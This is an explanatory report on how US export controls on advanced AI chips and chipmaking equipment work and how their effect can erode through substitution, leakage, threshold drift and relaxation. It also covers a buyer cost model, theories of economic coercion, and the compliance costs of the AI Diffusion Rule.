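# How US Controls on AI Computing Power Erode Over Time

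## What the United States controls and what counts as erosion

US export controls on computing power for artificial intelligence (AI) limit who may buy, receive or use the most advanced AI chips and the machines that make those chips. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), an agency of the Commerce Department, writes and enforces the controls. It issued the first in October 2022, aimed mainly at China, and has revised them many times since.

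The rules target compute, the processing power used to train and run AI models. In *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), BIS justified the rules on the grounds that models trained on advanced chips can help design weapons and surveillance systems, and that China wants such models to surpass the United States and its allies militarily. *Beyond Chips*, a think-tank analysis from the American Action Forum, gives a further reason for targeting compute rather than the other ingredients of AI. China has plenty of data, factories and skilled people, while compute is scarce and comes through a supply chain that governments can control.

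In practice, the rules divide the world's buyers by country and headquarters location into those with free access to US-controlled compute, those with conditional access, and those with none. We call this division the partition. Formal repeal is only one of several ways it can become less effective.

### The compute stack

AI computing reaches users through a stack of layers, each of which depends on the ones beneath it. The bottom layer is the equipment that makes chips. The layers above it are, in order, the chips and their memory, the servers and networks that connect them, the software that runs on them, the cloud services that rent them out, and the AI models.

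The United States and its allies have their firmest hold on chipmaking equipment. Five companies dominate the market: Applied Materials, Lam Research and KLA in the United States, Tokyo Electron in Japan and ASML in the Netherlands. According to the American Action Forum, the United States created 41 percent of the market's value added in 2024, and Europe and Japan 24 percent each. A newcomer would have to match many kinds of machine at once, because a chip factory needs all of them. But more than half of the allied share lies outside the United States, so Washington cannot use this position alone. According to the same analysis, European and Asian controls have usually been looser than American ones, which lets foreign suppliers sell what US companies may not.

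The United States also has a strong, though newer, position in chip design. Chips from US companies supplied 96 percent of the world's AI compute capacity in the last quarter of 2025 (Nvidia 67 percent, Google 18 and Amazon 11). Huawei, the Chinese technology company, had a small but growing share. These shares are based on who designed the chips, and are little guide to where the chips are now or who uses them. The designers depend on other companies for manufacturing. Factories in Taiwan make most of the leading chips, and two South Korean companies and Micron, a US company, make most of the high-bandwidth memory (HBM) stacked beside the processor. BIS also controls exports of HBM.

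US control over the layers above the chips depends mostly on the chips themselves. Companies in many countries can assemble a server or run a data center if they can get the processors. Buyers can leave Nvidia's programming platform, CUDA, but switching is expensive because they have to rewrite code and retrain staff. US control is weakest over the top layer, the models. The American Action Forum cites China's DeepSeek models as evidence that developers can adapt to scarce compute. However, in 2026 the Trump administration restricted foreign access to two of the most capable US models, Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5.

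Controls at different layers also take effect at different speeds. A ban on chip sales cuts what a buyer can install this year, while a ban on equipment sales has little effect on what China's factories can produce until several years from now.

### How a control works

The rules are part of the Export Administration Regulations. An exporter first checks the control list, which catalogs goods, software and technology by code. Entry 3A090 covers advanced AI chips, and entry 4A090 covers computers that contain them. If a product is on the list, its destination, recipient and intended use determine whether the exporter needs a license from BIS before shipping it.

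BIS announces in advance how it will judge the applications. Under a presumption of approval, it grants the license unless it finds a reason not to. Under a presumption of denial, it refuses by default. Case-by-case review has no default, and BIS and other agencies weigh each application on its facts. Companies are more likely to apply when the outcome is open, so BIS expected about 100 more applications a year when it moved some chips for China from presumed denial to case-by-case review in *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026).

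BIS sorts destinations into country groups. Group D:1 covers countries that raise national security concerns, D:4 covers those that raise missile technology concerns, and D:5 covers those under a US arms embargo. D:5 includes China, which for these purposes includes Hong Kong. The rules name Macau separately but treat it the same way. In 2023 BIS required licenses for advanced chips going to any of the three groups, except for countries that also appear on either of two lists of closer partners, A:5 and A:6. It adopted a presumption of denial for D:5 and Macau and a presumption of approval for the rest, which form the core of the conditional class. BIS wanted to review those shipments because it feared that buyers there would pass chips on to China.

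BIS also controls chips by the buyer's headquarters, since a Chinese company could otherwise avoid the location-based controls by building its data center in another country. A seller needs a license if the buyer, or its ultimate parent company, is headquartered in a D:5 country or Macau, wherever the chips are going. BIS explained in 2023 that it wanted to stop such companies from setting up cloud or data servers abroad and training their models there.

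The two tests can produce odd results. Under the January 2026 rule, a Chinese company that imports a server with Nvidia's H200, a chip from 2023, from the United States into China can get case-by-case review. If it wants the same server for its own data center in Malaysia, it faces a presumption of denial.

The foreign direct product rule extends these controls to goods that never enter the United States. Suppose a company in Shanghai designs an AI chip and orders it from a factory in Taiwan. No American company is part of the sale, but the factory almost certainly uses American machines or design software. If it does, and the chip meets the limits in entry 3A090, the factory needs a US license to deliver it. Factories cannot always tell what a customer's chip will be able to do, so BIS told them in 2023 that a design with more than 50 billion transistors and HBM is a sign that they probably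 need a license. Control of the bottom layer of the stack both limits what China can make at home and gives Washington legal authority over what other countries make for China.

### How BIS scores a chip

BIS decides whether a chip belongs in entry 3A090 mainly by its total processing performance, or TPP:

TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length

MacTOPS is the theoretical maximum number of multiply-accumulate steps a chip can do per second, in trillions. Each step multiplies two numbers and adds the result to a third, and most AI computing consists of these steps. The formula multiplies by 2 because chipmakers count the multiplication and the addition as separate operations, so 2 × MacTOPS is usually the speed on the datasheet. Bit length is the size of the numbers being multiplied. Including it lets TPP compare chip speeds measured at different bit lengths. For example, 600 trillion operations per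 second at 8 bits and 300 trillion at 16 bits both give a TPP of 4,800.

Nvidia (2023) advertises 3,958 trillion 8-bit operations per second for the H200, but notes that this figure assumes "sparsity", a mode in which the chip skips some of the zeros in its data. BIS counts performance without sparsity, which Nvidia states is half as high for the H100, an earlier chip with the same speed. Halving the H200's figure gives 1,979 trillion operations per second, so its TPP is 1,979 × 8 = 15,832. The 16-bit figures give the same TPP. When the results differ between bit lengths, BIS uses the highest.

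In October 2023 BIS set the main limit at 4,800, less than a third of the H200's score. A chip that scores as low as 1,600 can also fall under the control if it has enough performance per square millimeter of silicon. Otherwise a designer could get under the limit by splitting one large chip into several small ones. The control doesn't cover chips below 4,800 that are neither designed nor marketed for data centers, such as graphics cards for games. If such chips score above 4,800, sellers may be able to ship them after notifying BIS, without a full license.

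BIS still uses total processing performance (TPP) and has added new thresholds. The January 2026 rule allows case-by-case review for chips below 21,000 TPP, including the H200. The November 2026 rule on remote access applies to data centers that provide more than 12 million TPP to customers from the denied group, a threshold that 758 H200s exceed.

TPP measures only arithmetic performance. The H100 and H200 have the same score, but the H200 has 141 gigabytes of memory to the H100's 80 and moves data in and out of it about 43 percent faster. This difference matters a good deal to buyers because a chip running a model to answer questions often spends much of its time waiting for data. To account for this, BIS added a second ceiling in January 2026, limiting memory bandwidth to 6,500 gigabytes per second. The H200, at 4,800, is also below this ceiling.

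### The rules from October 2022 to November 2026

- October 2022: BIS, in *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022), put advanced chips, supercomputers and some chipmaking equipment for China under license, along with American help for advanced chip production there.
- October 2023: BIS introduced the TPP limits, extended the license requirement to more countries and added control by headquarters.
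- December 2024: BIS refined the chip and equipment controls and widened their reach abroad, in *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls* (2024).
- January 15, 2025: The outgoing Biden administration published the AI Diffusion Rule, formally *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), which would have required licenses worldwide and covered the weights of some AI models.
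- January 16, 2025: BIS told chip factories to presume that certain advanced chips fall under the controls unless there is evidence otherwise, in *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025).
- May 2025: The Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the AI Diffusion Rule.
- November 2025: BIS suspended a six-week-old rule on affiliates of blacklisted companies until November 9, 2026, by a notice in the Federal Register (2025).
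- January 2026: BIS opened case-by-case review for exports of the H200 and similar chips to China.
- May 2026: BIS confirmed, in *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026), that control by headquarters still applied.
- November 2026: BIS brought remote access under license, added license requirements for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, and formally withdrew most of the AI Diffusion Rule, as the law firm Morrison Foerster (2026), in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access*, describes.

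Controls sometimes loosen, but Morrison Foerster sees a long-term trend toward tighter ones, "albeit in fits and starts". That is a fair reading of the rules, though controls can have less effect even as the rules grow longer.

### What erosion means

Erosion is a lasting fall in how far the partition changes who can use how much compute. For a buyer in the denied group, a simple way to write the size of that change is:

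effect = 1 − (compute the buyer can use with the controls ÷ compute it would use without them)

A hypothetical example shows why the second quantity matters. Suppose Chinese developers would use 100 units of compute without the controls and get 30 with them, so the effect of the controls is a 70 percent reduction. Three years later, they would use 300 units without the controls and get 90 with them. Their compute has tripled, but the effect is still a 70 percent reduction. If they instead got 210 units, the reduction would be 30 percent, and the controls would have eroded.

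Neither growth in China's compute nor a good Chinese model shows by itself that the controls are failing. The American Action Forum compares the present rules with the Cold War controls that the United States and its allies coordinated against the Soviet bloc. Those controls delayed the bloc's technology but did not prevent it, and the Forum recommends judging today's controls as a way to slow China down. People will therefore judge the same evidence differently depending on whether they expected the controls to stop China or to delay it.

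The formula depends on what buyers would have done without the controls, which nobody can observe. But the effect shrinks in five ways that are at least partly observable: permitted buyers leave, excluded buyers build substitutes, restricted chips leak, thresholds lose their meaning, and the controlling government relaxes its rules.

When a permitted buyer switches to non-US chips, it may have as much compute as before, but the United States has less control over it because US conditions are attached to US-controlled chips. The operator of a data center in Southeast Asia has to care who rents it if it runs on Nvidia hardware, but has much less reason to if it runs on Chinese hardware. Measuring this erosion requires knowing what share of new AI compute in third countries comes from outside the US stack, and whether it replaces American chips or adds to them. Some companies raised this danger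 early, warning in comments on the 2022 rule that the burden on firms that re-export goods could lead manufacturers to stop using American parts in their products. In response, BIS required sellers to mark controlled items on their invoices so that foreign companies could recognize them more easily.

Measuring substitution inside the denied group requires a different count, the number of AI chips Chinese companies make multiplied by the performance each one delivers in real use. Expressing the total in a common unit, such as the number of Nvidia H100s that would do the same work, keeps many weak chips from looking like a lot of compute. Plans for new factories are poor evidence of output because a factory may lack equipment, its chips may fail tests, or there may not be enough HBM to go with them.

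Leakage covers both chips that smugglers bring into China and chips elsewhere that Chinese companies use remotely. Their combined share of all the compute that Chinese developers have is the useful measure, but it is hard to determine. The American Action Forum says that enforcers cannot track AI chips effectively at scale, and an increase in court cases can mean either more smuggling or better policing.

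A threshold can become less effective without anyone evading it, because the number in the regulation stays the same while engineers link more chips together or find ways to reach the same result with less computing. Measuring this erosion would require tracking, each year, the best model that a developer can train or run on hardware below the limit. It would also require checking how well TPP still predicts a chip's speed at actual AI work, since the H100 and H200 have the same TPP despite their differences.

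Relaxation is the easiest route to notice because the text of a rule is public. It is also the easiest to misread, because the rule's effect depends on how many licenses BIS grants, how many chips arrive under them, and whether anyone punishes violations. Relaxation can also happen quickly, since US law lets BIS change these rules without prior notice or public comment. The January 2026 rule took effect the day it was published.

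### Why a rule and its effect can part

Cloud computing is the clearest case of buyers lawfully getting around a rule that remained in force. The law firm Wiley, in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), traces the gap to January 2009, when BIS advised that providing computing capacity through a cloud was not subject to the export regulations. BIS repeated that view in 2014. The controls based on a company's headquarters, added in 2023, covered Chinese companies that owned chips abroad but not those that rented them from someone else, so a developer in China could use processors it had no right to buy. BIS announced the remedy in *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), describing its aim as preventing circumvention of existing restrictions.

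A rule can also stand while the government declines to enforce it. The AI Diffusion Rule remained in the regulations for a year and a half after BIS decided not to enforce it, and exporters became unsure whether older requirements still applied. Some asked whether they still needed licenses to sell to Chinese-owned companies in third countries, and BIS answered at the end of May 2026 that they did. Rosenbaum and Levitt (2026), in *BIS Publishes Guidance Regarding License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items*, add that the Government Accountability Office, which audits the government for Congress, had ruled earlier that month that BIS should have submitted its decision not to enforce the rule to Congress. They expect the ruling to have little practical effect, because the auditors cannot force BIS to enforce anything. The doubt among exporters probably matters more for erosion, because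 a seller who believes a requirement has lapsed may ship without a license.

Formal rule changes can also have little practical effect. When BIS formally withdrew most of the AI Diffusion Rule in November 2026, it removed a worldwide licensing system but changed little for most exporters, who had not been operating under that system. The January 2026 rule is a harder case because its change in review policy did make new shipments possible. But chips move only if someone applies, BIS approves, and the buyer wants the chips and is free to take them. Even then, shipments of a product to China and Macau may not exceed half of what its maker has shipped to customers in the United States.

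The routes can also work against each other. A licensed H200 in a Chinese data center adds compute that the controls were meant to deny, but it may also take a sale from a Chinese chipmaker that needs customers to improve. Whether such sales weaken or strengthen the partition depends on how close the Chinese alternative already is and how much it costs a buyer to switch stacks.

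## When a buyer leaves the US stack: a cost model

Buyers in the denied group are outside the US stack whether they like it or not. A buyer in a third country, meaning any country other than the United States and those it denies access, usually has a choice. A data center operator in Malaysia or Brazil can buy Nvidia chips and accept the American conditions, or look for chips that come without them. The political scientists Farrell and Newman (2019), in *Weaponised Interdependence*, argue that states stay in a network that another state controls only while the benefits exceed the costs, and that companies may leave for the same reason. For a buyer of compute, a simple inequality expresses this choice in money. The buyer stays while:

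yearly advantage of US compute + (switching cost ÷ years of use) > yearly compliance cost + (chance of a cut-off in a year × loss from a cut-off)

The left side is what the buyer gives up by leaving, and the right side is what it escapes.

### What moves each term

The yearly advantage is how much more the buyer earns or saves each year by using US chips instead of the best available alternative, before subtracting the burden of US rules. It includes differences in speed, price, electricity use and ready-made software. The advantage shrinks if Chinese chips improve faster than American ones, if Chinese suppliers cut their prices, or if Washington lets the buyer have only older American chips.

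The switching cost is the one-off expense of rewriting code, retraining staff and refitting data centers. Dividing it by the number of years the buyer expects to use the new system makes it comparable with the yearly terms. The switching cost tends to fall as engineers write better tools for moving software. It is also lower for a company building its first data center, which has little old code to move.

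Compliance costs include lawyers, audits, security measures and time spent waiting for licenses. They rise when BIS adds conditions and fall as companies gain experience or qualify for exemptions.

The buyer estimates the chance of a cut-off, and events elsewhere can change that estimate. *How to Fight an Economic War* (Fishman, 2026) gives an example from finance. The United States sanctioned Russia after the annexation of Crimea in 2014, and China, which was not the target, launched its own system for clearing international payments the next year. European governments are now building cloud services beyond US reach because they fear that Washington could exploit US companies' dominance of the cloud market.

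A buyer's decision to leave depends on how much riskier the US supplier is than the alternative. China also cuts off customers, and its 2025 restrictions on rare earths led Ford to close a factory temporarily. Joint action by allies can also leave buyers without a safer alternative. After the G7 countries froze Russia's central bank reserves in 2022, the dollar's share of international payments rose, while the shares of the euro, the pound and the yen fell. Fishman argues that this happened because users saw those currencies as just as exposed to sanctions as the dollar.

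The loss from a cut-off depends on whether the buyer owns or rents its chips. An owner would normally keep its existing chips but lose access to new ones, support and software updates, so the damage would build up over time. A customer that rents chips through a cloud could lose all access in a day.

### A worked example

The figures below are invented. They describe the same buyer before and after a good Chinese alternative appears.

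| | First case | Second case |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly advantage of US compute | $60m | $15m |
| Switching cost over 4 years | $80m, or $20m a year | $20m, or $5m a year |
| Yearly compliance cost | $15m | $15m |
| Expected yearly loss from a cut-off | 5% × $400m = $20m | 10% × $400m = $40m |
| Cost of leaving against cost of staying | $80m against $35m | $20m against $55m |
| Decision | Stay | Leave |
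| Break-even chance of a cut-off | 16.25% | 1.25% |

The break-even chance is the risk at which the two sides are equal:

break-even chance = (yearly advantage + yearly share of switching cost − compliance cost) ÷ loss from a cut-off

In the first case this is (60 + 20 − 15) ÷ 400, or 16.25 percent. In the second it is (15 + 5 − 15) ÷ 400, or 1.25 percent. The better a buyer's alternative, the less political risk it takes to make the buyer leave.

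The better alternative mattered more than the higher risk in the buyer's decision to leave. If only the risk had doubled, the buyer would have stayed, because the US stack's advantage and the switching cost would have totaled $80m, against $55m for risk and compliance. If only the advantage and switching cost had fallen, it would have left, because they would have totaled $20m against $35m. Even with no compliance cost, the buyer in the second case would have left, because the risk alone was $40m against the same $20m.

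The example probably overstates the case for leaving because it holds the loss from a cut-off at $400m. A strong Chinese alternative makes leaving cheaper, but it also reduces that loss, since the buyer can replace what was cut off. At a 10 percent risk of a cut-off, the buyer in the second case would stay if the loss fell below $50m.

### What the inequality leaves out

The inequality applies only if the buyer can get enough of the alternative. If Chinese factories can't make enough chips for China, a foreign buyer that wants to leave may have to stay or wait.

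The cost model also considers each buyer separately, so it leaves out how one buyer's switch affects the next. The first company to move a large AI system to Chinese chips has to find and fix many software problems. Later companies can hire its engineers and reuse its tools, so their switching costs are lower. Departures could therefore be slow for years and then suddenly speed up.

Buyers can also split their purchases. Suppose the first-case buyer puts the risk of a cut-off at 15 percent, just below break-even. Staying costs it $75m a year and leaving costs $80m. If it moves a fifth of its computing to Chinese chips, it gives up a fifth of the advantage ($12m), pays the full switching cost ($20m a year) and still has to comply with US rules ($15m). If a working second system reduces the loss from a cut-off to $100m, the expected loss adds another $15m. The total is $62m, less than either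 staying or leaving. Some erosion can therefore begin before any buyer has a reason to leave entirely.

China's payment system is an example of this kind of insurance. About 1,700 institutions participate in it, far fewer than in SWIFT, the messaging network that most of the world's banks use. Fishman argues that Beijing wants a system it could expand quickly in a crisis and is not trying to replace the dollar. *Programmable Sovereignty* applies similar reasoning to AI, proposing that countries pool just enough compute to make their dependence on foreign suppliers reversible.

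A buyer can leave one layer of the stack and remain on another. Much of the interest in "AI sovereignty", the idea that countries should own their AI systems, leads to purchases of American chips. Stanford HAI's *The Commercial Landscape of AI Sovereignty Offerings* identifies Nvidia as a main promoter and beneficiary of the idea. According to the consultancy Deloitte, Nvidia expected to sell $20 billion of chips for such projects in 2025. A government that moves its data from an American cloud to a national one that runs on Nvidia chips has reduced some risks, but it still depends on US export licenses.

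A stack independent of both powers would be harder to build. Stanford FSI's *AI Sovereignty, Diffusion, and Risk* describes a "third stack" of open-source models and varied hardware as viable only if middle powers agree on standards and pool their purchasing as a group.

### Buyers without lawful access

The inequality doesn't apply to a Chinese company that BIS refuses to license, because the company can't get the chips by complying. If it wants to own hardware, it has to choose between leaked American chips and domestic ones.

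Suppose a smuggled chip does the work of two domestic chips but has a 20 percent chance of never arriving. On average, each one ordered provides the work of 1.6 domestic chips (0.8 × 2), so a company should pay up to 1.6 times the domestic price. If domestic chips improve until a smuggled one does only 1.25 times as much work, the company has no reason to pay a premium (0.8 × 1.25 = 1). If domestic chips are scarce, it may pay far more or buy both.

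Tighter enforcement raises the risk for this company and pushes it toward domestic chips. That reduces leakage but gives Chinese chipmakers customers and revenue. If their products improve as a result, buyers in third countries gain an alternative too.

Some evidence suggests that export controls encourage this kind of investment. *Geoeconomic Pressure* (Clayton, Coppola, Maggiori and colleagues, 2026) used language models to identify how companies respond to pressure from governments. Companies affected by tariffs mostly changed their prices, while those affected by export controls were disproportionately likely to invest in research and development. A main source was companies' earnings calls with investors (Pflueger, *Discussion*, 2026), which are good evidence of what companies try to do but weaker evidence that they succeed.

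### How a network becomes a weapon

The compute stack gives Washington leverage because many buyers depend on a few suppliers. Farrell and Newman explain this kind of dependence by describing the world economy as a set of networks that link companies and institutions through their dealings. New members tend to connect to those that already have the most links, since these offer the most partners, the lowest costs or the best information. A few members become hubs, which are hard to leave because a rival has to persuade many users to move together.

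SWIFT is one of their main cases. A group of European and American banks founded it in 1973 to replace slow, insecure telegrams. It served about 500 firms in 22 countries in 1977 and some 11,000 institutions in more than 200 countries by 2016. Its founders wanted efficiency, but the network they built also gave governments a means of coercion.

A state can use a hub to watch what passes through, which Farrell and Newman call the panopticon effect, or to shut others out, which they call the chokepoint effect. It needs legal or physical authority over the hub and domestic institutions that can use this authority. The United States had both for financial messaging, with help from its allies. On the internet, it could collect information through American companies but lacked the institutions to make them exclude other countries. Some markets have no hub to control. Oil, for example, has many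 suppliers, so no state can easily cut a buyer off.

Farrell and Newman expected other countries to respond by protecting themselves. They cite the 2018 US decision to cut off ZTE, a Chinese telecom company, which appears to have led Beijing to reconsider its reliance on foreign chipmakers. But they thought adversaries would erode the networks only slowly. Change could come faster if US allies turned away, because the allies control important hubs or could build credible alternatives.

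### Why coercion invites diversification

The economists Clayton, Maggiori and Schreger (2026), in *A Theory of Economic Coercion and Fragmentation*, turn this idea into a formal model. One country, the hegemon, controls an input that others want. The game has three steps:

1. Each government taxes or subsidizes its own companies' use of the hegemon's input and of a domestic alternative.
2. The hegemon makes each foreign company an offer: meet certain demands or lose the input.
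3. The companies accept or refuse, and then produce.

A company accepts only if

value with access − cost of the demands ≥ value without access

The hegemon's power is the gap between the two values, because that gap is the most it can demand. In the first case of the worked example, the corresponding gap is $80m a year. In the model, a company loses access only by refusing an offer, never at random.

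The hegemon demands everything up to this limit, which leaves foreign companies no better off than they would be without access. A foreign government that expects this gains by building up the domestic alternative its companies would use without access. In the simplest version of the model, the alternative improves as more companies use it, so any use of the hegemon's input weakens the alternative. Each government then subsidizes the alternative and bans the hegemon's input completely, leaving the hegemon with no power.

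Clayton and colleagues call this result stark, and their general model predicts only a tendency in this direction. They also describe a "fragmentation doom loop", in which each country that leaves a shared system makes it less useful to the rest and so gives them more reason to leave. In the basic model, every country ends up worse off than if there had been no hegemon.

The hegemon can do better by committing to take only a small, fixed share of the value that companies get from access to its input. Other governments then let the companies keep using the input, and both sides gain. Predictable licensing would be such a commitment for the United States, but BIS can change its rules without notice, so buyers have reason to doubt that any promise will last. Fishman wants Congress to put more sectors off-limits to sanctions and to restrict the president's power to sanction treaty allies.

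Companies and governments may also judge the same dependence differently. A company considers its own costs and ignores how its choice affects the rest of the country. Clayton, Maggiori and Schreger argue in another paper, *The Targets of Geoeconomic Coercion*, that a hegemon can exploit this by making demands that cost a company little but are worth much more to the hegemon. A data center operator might therefore be happy to stay on US chips while its government has good reason to pay it to diversify.

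### Why power falls faster than market share

A hegemon's power depends heavily on the last few percent of the market. In the model, cutting off a country raises the cost of its imported supplies of an input by this factor:

cost increase = (1 ÷ (1 − s))^(1 ÷ (σ − 1))

Here s is the share of those imports that the hegemon controls, and σ measures how easily buyers can substitute one supplier's product for another's.

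If σ is 2 and the hegemon controls 95 percent of the imports, a cut-off makes them 20 times as expensive. If it controls 85 percent, they become about 6.7 times as expensive. The price after a cut-off is two-thirds lower because the share of supply outside the hegemon's control has tripled, from 5 to 15 percent. A higher σ means that buyers have closer substitutes, so control of the market gives the hegemon less power. With σ at 6, the value that Clayton and colleagues use for goods, a cut-off raises the price by only 82 percent when the hegemon controls 95 percent of the imports, and by 46 percent when it controls 85 percent.

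Their full measure of power is logarithmic and allows for domestic production. In its simplest form, a drop in the dominant supplier's share from 95 to 85 percent reduces its power by more than a third. They conclude that an alternative supplier with a 10 percent share can be enough for a small or medium-sized economy to resist much of the pressure. Diversifying a few key inputs would therefore add a lot of security without breaking up world trade.

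### How well the theory fits AI compute

AI compute is about as concentrated as the theory requires. Fishman puts Nvidia's share of the AI chip market above 85 percent, and TRENDS Group's *The Compute Hierarchy* puts its share of AI graphics processors at 88 percent. TRENDS Group also notes that one Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes more than 90 percent of the most advanced chips, using machines that only ASML can supply. US designers' share of world AI compute capacity was 96 percent in late 2025. In the simplest form of the power measure, a fall to 90 percent would reduce US power by 28 percent. This estimate is rough because the formula uses the share of each country's imports, while world capacity includes China's own. Clayton and colleagues estimated power over broad sectors such as finance and manufacturing, but not over AI chips.

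The foreign direct product rule gives the United States the legal reach that Farrell and Newman describe, but in practice Washington relies on Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea to cooperate. If one of them stopped cooperating, the partition could weaken faster than Chinese chipmakers could weaken it alone.

Network effects are probably weaker for AI chips than in finance. A bank that leaves SWIFT has trouble paying the banks that remain, while a company that leaves Nvidia can still serve the same customers and can often run the same AI models after some engineering work. CUDA becomes more useful as more programmers write for it, but one buyer's departure does little harm to the others, so it seems less likely to trigger further departures than it would in payments.

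The power formula's least realistic assumption for this case is that a country losing access can buy as much as it wants from the remaining suppliers at the existing price. That is reasonable for one small country, but not for ten countries at once if China has few chips to export. A Chinese share of 10 percent would give buyers little protection if other customers had already claimed all of it. Clayton and colleagues say their measure should eventually include the time needed to build new capacity. Until Chinese supply can expand quickly, the formula probably overstates how much power the United States loses with each percentage point of market share.

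Their model also has only one hegemon, while a buyer leaving the US stack would probably depend on China instead. Clayton and colleagues note that a country like China may sell its exports cheaply to discourage others from building their own industries, then use their dependence later. Cheap Chinese chips would reduce the advantage of US compute today but expose the buyer to pressure from Beijing. A cautious government therefore has a reason to keep some American chips even when Chinese ones are cheaper.

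## What compliance costs and how buyers respond

The cost model treats the compliance burden as one yearly figure, but the burden has many parts, and buyers do not bear all of them. The AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 shows the parts together because it set conditions for nearly every country. BIS never enforced the rule, so it shows what conditions access can carry but is only weak evidence of what compliance costs.

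### The AI Diffusion Rule

*The AI Diffusion Framework* (Harithas 2025), an analysis for the Washington think tank CSIS, describes three tiers of countries. Eighteen close partners, including Britain, Germany, Japan and Taiwan, would have had nearly unrestricted access to advanced chips. Countries under a US arms embargo, such as China and Russia, would have had no access. Most of the world fell in between, including India, Israel, Switzerland and Yemen. So did Poland and the Baltic states, despite their strong support for US security policy. Harithas infers that loyalty alone was not enough and that Washington also wanted partners to enforce export controls as strictly as the US did.

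Chips could reach a middle-tier country in four main ways.

| Route | Limit | In H100s | Main conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small orders | 26.9 million TPP per buyer per year | About 1,700 | Notice to BIS |
| Ordinary licenses | 790 million TPP per country through 2027 | About 50,000 | License needed, first come, first served |
| National validated end user | Separate allocation for each approved company | 100,000 by the end of 2025, rising to 320,000 by the end of 2027 | Security standards, review by four US departments |
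| Universal validated end user | 7 percent of the company's compute in any one middle-tier country | Depends on the company's size | Headquarters in a top-tier country or the United States, same standards and review |

The H100 figures come from dividing each limit by the chip's TPP of 15,832. The country cap covered the whole period to the end of 2027, and it would have allowed fewer chips as each one became more powerful. But small orders did not count against it. Neither did chips for validated end users, companies whose data centers the US government had approved in advance, according to BIS's *Public Information for Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*. The cap mainly limited companies without this approval.

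US cloud companies with universal approval had to keep at least 50 percent of their computing power in the United States and at least 75 percent in the United States and top-tier countries combined. A company with a million H100s could have put at most 250,000 in all middle-tier countries together, and at most 70,000 in Malaysia.

Approval came with 19 certification and policy requirements. Operators had to report where they installed chips, secure them in transit, vet staff, keep records and wipe or destroy old equipment. They also had to check their customers and tell the authorities when someone trained an advanced model. The strictest requirements protected model weights (the numbers that encode what a model has learned), for instance by limiting how fast anyone could copy data out. BIS also required data centers to meet FedRAMP High, a demanding US government standard for cloud security.

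BIS also encouraged foreign applicants to get assurances from their own governments first, and they had to show that they were cutting their dependence on Chinese suppliers. That is expensive for a data center built around cheap Chinese networking equipment. The large American cloud companies already had most of the necessary security systems and staff.

BIS's *AI Diffusion Rule* (2025) required even top-tier buyers to certify that they would not pass the chips to outsiders or rent them out to train controlled models for companies from other tiers. The seller had to send BIS this certificate if the buyer was receiving chips totaling 253 million TPP, or about 16,000 H100s.

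### Who objected and who defended it

Oracle, a US cloud company, was among the loudest critics. It had planned a $6.5 billion investment in Malaysia that Harithas thought would probably break the 7 percent limit. The limit was a share of each company's total computing power, so a company with three times Oracle's total could have built three times as much in Malaysia. The research firm SemiAnalysis concluded in *2025 AI Diffusion Export Controls* that the design favored Google, Microsoft and Amazon over foreign providers and smaller cloud companies from the middle tier.

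Microsoft also objected, although it stood to gain from that advantage. In February 2025 it argued that customers in countries such as Poland, India and Switzerland would turn to China if they could not count on American supply. Nvidia opposed the rule from the start. In May 2025 its chief executive, Jensen Huang, called export control "a failure" when discussing the Biden administration's restrictions on China (Tom's Hardware, *Export control was a failure*).

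The Biden administration defended the rule on grounds of security and dependence. The White House's *Ensuring U.S. Security and Economic Strength in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) argued that the United States should not move such a critical technology offshore and should ensure that "the world's AI runs on American rails". It also said the rule would simplify licensing, and for some buyers it would have. Companies in parts of the Middle East and Central Asia already needed a license for every purchase, and the rule would have let them place small orders without one. Anthropic, the AI company, backed the rule but wanted a lower limit on unlicensed orders, because smugglers could split a large purchase into many small ones.

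Thirty front companies, each buying 1,699 H100s a year, could together have bought more than their country's three-year cap. CSIS's *The AI Diffusion Framework and the Foundry Due Diligence Rule* points out that BIS appeared to rely on buyers to report how much of their allowance they had used, and that sellers usually can't see whether a customer passes chips on.

Companies had until May 15, 2025, to comply with the AI diffusion rule. Shortly before that date, BIS called off enforcement and promised to formally repeal and replace the rule, as Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits* recounts. BIS did both 18 months later in *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026).

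Harithas expected the Trump administration to keep and expand the Diffusion Rule. That prediction was wrong about the worldwide system, but the November 2026 rule revived conditional access for five countries. Four of them (Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Brazil) were on Harithas's list of the places the Diffusion Rule would hurt most.

### What sellers pay

Sellers and manufacturers do much of the checking. The January 2025 due diligence rule requires chip factories to find out who their customers are and what the customers' chips can do. It covers processors made with 16- or 14-nanometer technology or anything more advanced, whether or not they are meant for AI. If a factory can't get a reliable statement of a chip's performance from an approved designer or packaging company, it may be unable to ship the chip even if it is below the limits. CSIS judged that the heaviest duties fell on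 the factories, which also have to report to BIS.

The November 2026 rule requires chip exporters and data centers to look for direct or indirect Chinese ownership and control among their customers. A separate bill on remote access, which the House passed in January 2026, may add more checks. Wise (2026), in *House Passes Remote Access Security Act*, advised cloud companies to expect to verify customers and document individual transactions.

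Sellers can lose more in sales while they wait than they spend on the checks. *No Red Flags*, a SemiAnalysis article (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026), cites reports that Nvidia told manufacturers to halt AI server shipments to the four Southeast Asian countries covered by the new rule. Dell and Supermicro have also reportedly warned buyers in the region that they can't deliver outstanding server orders. The rule requires a license for these sales but does not ban them, and Yicai Global's *SE Asian Data Center Boom to Likely Cool as Nvidia Tightens Supply* describes Nvidia's suspension as temporary.

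### What foreign operators pay

Delay can be a data center operator's largest compliance cost. An operator that borrowed $500 million at 8 percent for a building, power supply and cooling system would pay about $3.3 million a month in interest while it waited for chips. In fiscal 2023, BIS took an average of 38 days to process license applications for all kinds of goods. A wait that long would cost the operator about $4 million in interest, and a six-month wait would cost $20 million, plus lost rent.

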